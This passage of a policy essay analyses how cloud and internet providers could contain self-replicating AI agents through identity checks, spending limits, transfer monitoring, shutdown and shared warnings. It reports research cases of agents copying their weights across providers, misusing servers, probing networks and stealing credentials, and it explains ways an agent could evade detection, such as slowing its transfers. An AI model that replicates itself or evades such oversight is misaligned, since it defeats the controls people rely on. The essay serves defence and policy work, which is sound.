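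The formula leaves out, among other things, that vulnerable machines run out and that investigators who find one copy may be able to trace others, so real growth should slow down where the formula has it continue. But *T* is an average, and a few long-lived copies can raise it a lot. If providers remove nine copies out of ten after one day and miss the tenth for 91 days, the average is still ten days. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant, which found that companies took a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. The average is probably longer, because some intruders go undetected for months.

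### Knowing who rents the machine

Banks have to check who their customers are, and in January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed similar checks for cloud companies. According to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the rule would have required American providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records on them. Egan, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Cloud Customer*, note that BIS could also have restricted or prohibited dealings with particular countries or people who had abused American cloud services.

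Identity checks would lower *s* for an agent that tries to rent its own server. Models struggled with such checks in UK AISI's 2025 tests. This obstacle may last longer than most, because learning to do office work doesn't teach an agent to pose as a person. The checks wouldn't stop a criminal who rents the first machine under a real or stolen name, or an agent that already works inside its employer's account.

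A verified company could still have thousands of agents running that no employee is watching. Providers could require every account that an agent controls to have a named person who approves a maximum number of copies. The provider would need a way to reach this person that the agent can't use. Otherwise, an agent with access to its owner's email could approve its own copies.

Spending limits directly cap *T* for a copy running on rented hardware. Qwen3.6-27B, the model in Palisade's three-continent chain, runs on a single processor that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. A $100 limit on new accounts would stop a copy of it after two to four days, and the larger 122-billion-parameter model within a day. An agent that could open a second account would get another $100, so the limit depends on identity checks that link accounts to one person. The limit would do little to stop an agent that consists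 of text files and uses somebody else's model, because such an agent can run for months on $100.

Payment companies could check identities too, but the rules for digital coins have gaps. In June 2026, American regulators proposed requiring companies that issue stablecoins, digital coins tied to an ordinary currency, to check their customers' identities. Mondaq's *Know Your Stablecoin Customer* (2026) explains that the checks would cover only the primary market, where customers deal directly with the issuer. An AI agent that earned coins from someone who already owned them would not have to identify itself to the issuer. The server company that accepted the coins would have to check the agent's identity instead.

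### What the law requires in 2026

The American identity-check rule seems to have stalled. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed it as a proposal in March 2025, and Commerce does not appear to have issued a final version since. The proposal, which Justia (2024) reproduces, drew on two executive orders. President Trump revoked the one on AI in January 2025. The other, which told Commerce to propose the identity checks, relied on a national emergency over cyberattacks. The White House extended that emergency in March 2026 (Federal Register, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, 2026), so Commerce could probably revive the checks without a new law.

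In November 2026 BIS introduced a rule that makes companies find out who uses their computers, but for a different purpose. Suppliers of advanced AI chips now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Russia or certain other countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if a data centre refuses to give information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says that suppliers and operators may also have to ask about their customers' customers and how they use the capacity.

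The BIS rule on remote access to US AI chips abroad would rarely apply to a self-replicating AI. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the rule's threshold at about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, and Palisade's larger model needs two. The rule also depends on where a customer has its headquarters, not on what software the customer runs. But it shows that the United States can impose duties on foreign data centres by controlling the chips they buy.

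The European Union regulates cloud companies' security more than how they check customers' identities. Its NIS2 directive requires cloud and data-centre companies to manage security risks and give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. Britain's 2018 network security regulations require cloud companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The EU's Digital Services Act forbids governments from imposing a general duty on hosting companies to monitor what customers store. A European law could require a provider to act on a specific warning about a self-replicating AI, but a duty to search every customer's machines would conflict with that rule.

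China is closer to having identity checks. Its 2017 Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to collect users' real identities for services such as internet access and online publishing, and large Chinese cloud companies ask customers to register under their real names. None of these laws was written to address self-replicating AI.

### Finding copies that nobody approved

Some evidence suggests that a provider can notice what a developer misses. *Let It Flow* reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall, not the team training ROME, gave the first sign that the agent was misusing the company's servers. The firewall reacted to network probing and apparent cryptocurrency mining, but nobody has shown that it would have flagged a copy of a model.

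According to Air and colleagues, copying leaves traces such as large file transfers, unusual use of graphics processors, new model-server programs and network scanning. They also explain why detection is hard in practice. Their agents moved the weights in several ways and set up each copy differently, so there was no fixed pattern to look for. Machine-learning companies also routinely move large models and start model servers, and copies can appear faster than security staff can respond.

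The variety of methods seems the least serious of these problems. The weights have to reach the new machine whichever method the agent chooses, and experts told Live Science they would expect such a large transfer to show up on a monitored network. The overlap with routine work is much harder to deal with, because honest customers download open-weight models from Hugging Face and start them on new servers every day.

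A provider can't tell from network traffic whether a model server is unexplained, meaning that no responsible person recognises it. Whenever an account starts a model server outside its approved limits, the provider could send the named person a short confirmation request. An honest customer could answer in about a minute, but the requests would have to be rare because a busy customer might approve them without reading.

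Monitoring would also slow down an agent that tried to avoid it. An agent that spread a 119-gigabyte transfer over ten days would use about 1.1 megabits a second, less than a typical video stream, but it would make only one attempt every ten days. At a 5% success rate, each copy would then have to survive for 200 days to replace itself. The agent could avoid this delay by having the new machine download the weights from a public site, so providers would have to monitor incoming as well as outgoing traffic.

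### Switching copies off and warning others

Alerts help only if somebody acts on them. OpenAI's security staff had a warning two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face but let the test continue. A shutdown duty would therefore need a deadline, which at the faster rates in the table would have to be a matter of hours.

Before deleting anything, the provider could block the suspected machine from opening connections to unfamiliar computers, which would bring *a* close to zero while the customer's existing service kept running. This would give the customer time to object and investigators time to look for other copies. Deleting one copy early could destroy the records that show where it had sent its successors.

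Palisade's chain of copies illustrates why providers would need to warn each other. The researchers rented its four machines from three companies: HyperStack, Spheron and JarvisLabs. HyperStack could have seen one large outgoing transfer, and JarvisLabs one incoming transfer followed by a new model server, neither of which is unusual. Spheron hosted two consecutive machines in the chain, so it could have seen a copy arrive, spread to a second machine and move on. But seeing the complete chain would have required information from all three companies. The chain took less than three hours, so the warnings would have had to be automatic.

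It is unclear what a warning should contain. A digital fingerprint of the weights would match every lawful copy of the same open-weight model. The agent's prompt is more distinctive, and in Palisade's chain each copy passed the original prompt on to the next. But a provider normally can't read its customers' files, and an agent could reword its prompt. Network addresses and account details would probably be more useful, though an agent can change these too.

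The United States has begun to build channels for such warnings. *Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight* (Austin and Barsky, 2026) describes an order of 2 June that creates an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse for government, industry and operators of critical infrastructure. The order also rejects mandatory licensing of AI development. A 2022 law will require critical infrastructure companies to report major cyber incidents to the government, but CISA, the agency in charge, missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule. In July 2026 it expected to finish by September, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). These reports would help other providers only if CISA passed them on quickly.

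### Copies on stolen and household machines

Identity checks and spending limits only work on a replicator that is a customer. Guan and colleagues built their worm to run on machines it had broken into, so it had no bill to pay and no account that a provider could close. They conclude that the central controls of commercial AI platforms are "structurally irrelevant" to such a worm.

That is true of companies that sell access to models, but only partly true of compute providers. Many of the best machines to take over are in data centres, and the company that rents one out can still see its traffic and disconnect it. The customer would be a victim whose identity had been properly verified, so the provider's best move would be to warn them. A worm of this kind also depends heavily on the few captured machines that have graphics processors, so defenders could disable many copies by finding those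 machines first.

Guan and colleagues deliberately left out features that would have hidden the worm, so a criminal's version would be harder to find. They suggest adapting the worm for defence by having it find and patch weaknesses. This would lower *s* on machines that no provider is watching.

On household devices, such as the television boxes that ran a model together in Anthropic's experiment, the internet provider is the only company well placed to act, and there is evidence that it can. When internet providers quarantined homes infected with Mirai, 92% of infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74% when nobody notified the customers, according to NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?*. If infections disappear at a steady rate, they would last about 5.5 days on average with quarantine and 10.4 days without. With a 5% success rate and two attempts a day, quarantine would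 lower *R* from 1.04 to 0.55.

The calculation assumes those two attempts a day, and an AI replicator might be harder to remove than Mirai was. Still, the result suggests that an old and fairly cheap measure could determine whether a slow replicator spreads or dies out. Zhou and Freeman expect such replicators to take days to double in number, which would give internet providers time to use this measure.

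Some copies would rely on a company's model instead of running their own. TechRadar describes Anthropic's warning about agents that steal people's login credentials for commercial AI services and run on the stolen accounts. The company that sells the model can cancel a stolen credential, which stops every copy that depends on it. It can also look for a single credential used from many unrelated places. The agent's own files could be as small as 50 kilobytes, as *personality self replicators* points out, so a search for large transfers would miss them.

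### Providers that don't cooperate

Suppose copies survive for three days with cooperative providers and 30 days with uncooperative ones, again with a 5% success rate and two attempts a day. If copies land on machines at random, *R* stays below 1 as long as fewer than about 26% of them land with uncooperative providers. But copies with uncooperative providers last longer and so leave more successors. If those successors also land mostly with uncooperative providers, *R* among them approaches 3, and the population grows however strict the other providers are.

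A cloud company that counted only the copies on its own servers could also wrongly conclude that it had stopped the spread, because copies can spread between different kinds of machine. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) shows a similar problem, using invented numbers for two classes of AI agent. Neither class could sustain an infection alone, but each also infects the other, so the combined growth factor is 1.092, enough for the infection to keep growing. Isolating agents from one another and preventing the infection from persisting lowers the factor to 0.381.

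Small firms may fail to cooperate because they can't afford to. A company with ten employees is unlikely to have anyone on duty overnight to answer a warning. Larger providers or a national agency could run the monitoring for them, which would be cheaper than requiring every firm to build its own. Shared monitoring wouldn't help with a firm that advertises its refusal to answer complaints, as some web hosts already do.

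### Privacy

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital-rights group, sets out the main objections to the 2024 proposal in *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*. CDT supported the aim of preventing malicious use of cloud services, but pointed out that a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without asking Americans for proof as well. Providers would also have had to keep foreign customers' payment details, telephone numbers, and the time and network address of each visit for long periods, and give them to Commerce on demand. CDT thought this might violate European data-protection law.

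The proposal would also have required providers to report foreign customers who trained certain large AI models. CDT argued that the Stored Communications Act, an American privacy law, prohibits providers from disclosing some of that information without a subpoena or other legal process. It asked Commerce to drop the compelled disclosures, limit them to companies the law does not cover, or explain how the disclosures would comply with it.

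A rule aimed at replication could avoid much of this. A provider needs to know that a responsible person exists and how to reach them, but the government needs a copy of its file on that person only if something goes wrong, and it could then get a court order. An independent identity service could check a passport once and give the provider only a confirmation. Detection could rely on the size and timing of transfers, without inspecting the contents of customers' files.

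These replies don't remove the problem. A journalist or dissident may have good reason to rent a server anonymously, and records of who contacted whom can reveal a lot even without the contents of the messages. Large stores of passport scans also attract thieves, and an agent with a stolen scan could more easily pass the next provider's identity check. Requiring identity checks only for machines powerful enough to run a capable model would protect most ordinary users, but it would miss agents that consist of text files.

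### The cost to lawful automation

Cloud customers pay for machines that start and stop automatically. If a large provider's customers start 10,000 model servers a day, wrongly flagging 0.5% of them would interrupt 50 legitimate servers. One might belong to a hospital whose appointment system has just added capacity for a busy morning. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned that the 2024 proposal would impose significant compliance requirements and that it defined providers broadly enough to include ordinary storage and networking companies.

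Approval in advance would avoid most of these interruptions. A customer could tell the provider that its agents may run up to 200 copies in two named regions until the end of the year, and the provider would not need to question copies within that limit. Many cloud accounts already have similar quotas for commercial reasons. If a customer exceeds its limits, blocking only unfamiliar outgoing connections would do less harm than shutting the service down. Some businesses would still lose time and money, and a law should probably let them claim compensation for careless shutdowns. It should also protect providers that act reasonably on a warning, or they will hesitate for longer than the formula allows.

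### What a provider could do without a treaty

| Measure | Term it mainly lowers | Who could start alone | What would need a law or treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | *s* | Any provider, though some customers would leave | A national law, so that competitors do the same |
| A named person and a limit on copies | *a* | Any provider, in its terms of service | Nothing at first |
| Spending limits on new accounts | *T* | Any provider | Nothing |
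| Alerts for unexplained servers and transfers | *T* | Any provider, on its own network | A law, if providers must report customers |
| Blocking and shutdown | *a* and *T* | Any provider, in its terms of service | A law to set deadlines and limit liability |
| Warnings between providers | *T* | Any group of willing providers | An agreement between states for warnings that contain personal data |
| Quarantine of household devices | *a* and *T* | Any internet provider | A national rule to make it universal |
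| Action against uncooperative providers | *T* | Nobody | A treaty, or conditions on chip sales |

Providers could adopt most of these measures before any international agreement, and many of them would also reduce fraud and ordinary malware, which gives providers a reason to pay for them. Identity checks are the main exception, because a provider that adopts them alone loses customers to those that don't. A national law would solve that problem among domestic providers, but customers could still move to foreign ones.

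Conditions on chip sales could partly replace a treaty. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that operators already selling access above the November threshold must get a licence within 90 days. The United States could make shutting down unapproved copies of AI systems a condition of these licences. But the rule covers only large operators that serve companies from the listed countries. A firm with a few dozen older processors could ignore it, as could a provider using Chinese chips.

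A treaty would be most useful when a government is the obstacle to enforcement. A state could order its cloud companies to remove foreign replicators while protecting its own replicators, and no provider could shut down an army's agent inside an enemy's air-gapped network. Governments would have to promise to act on each other's warnings even when the replicators came from their own armed forces.
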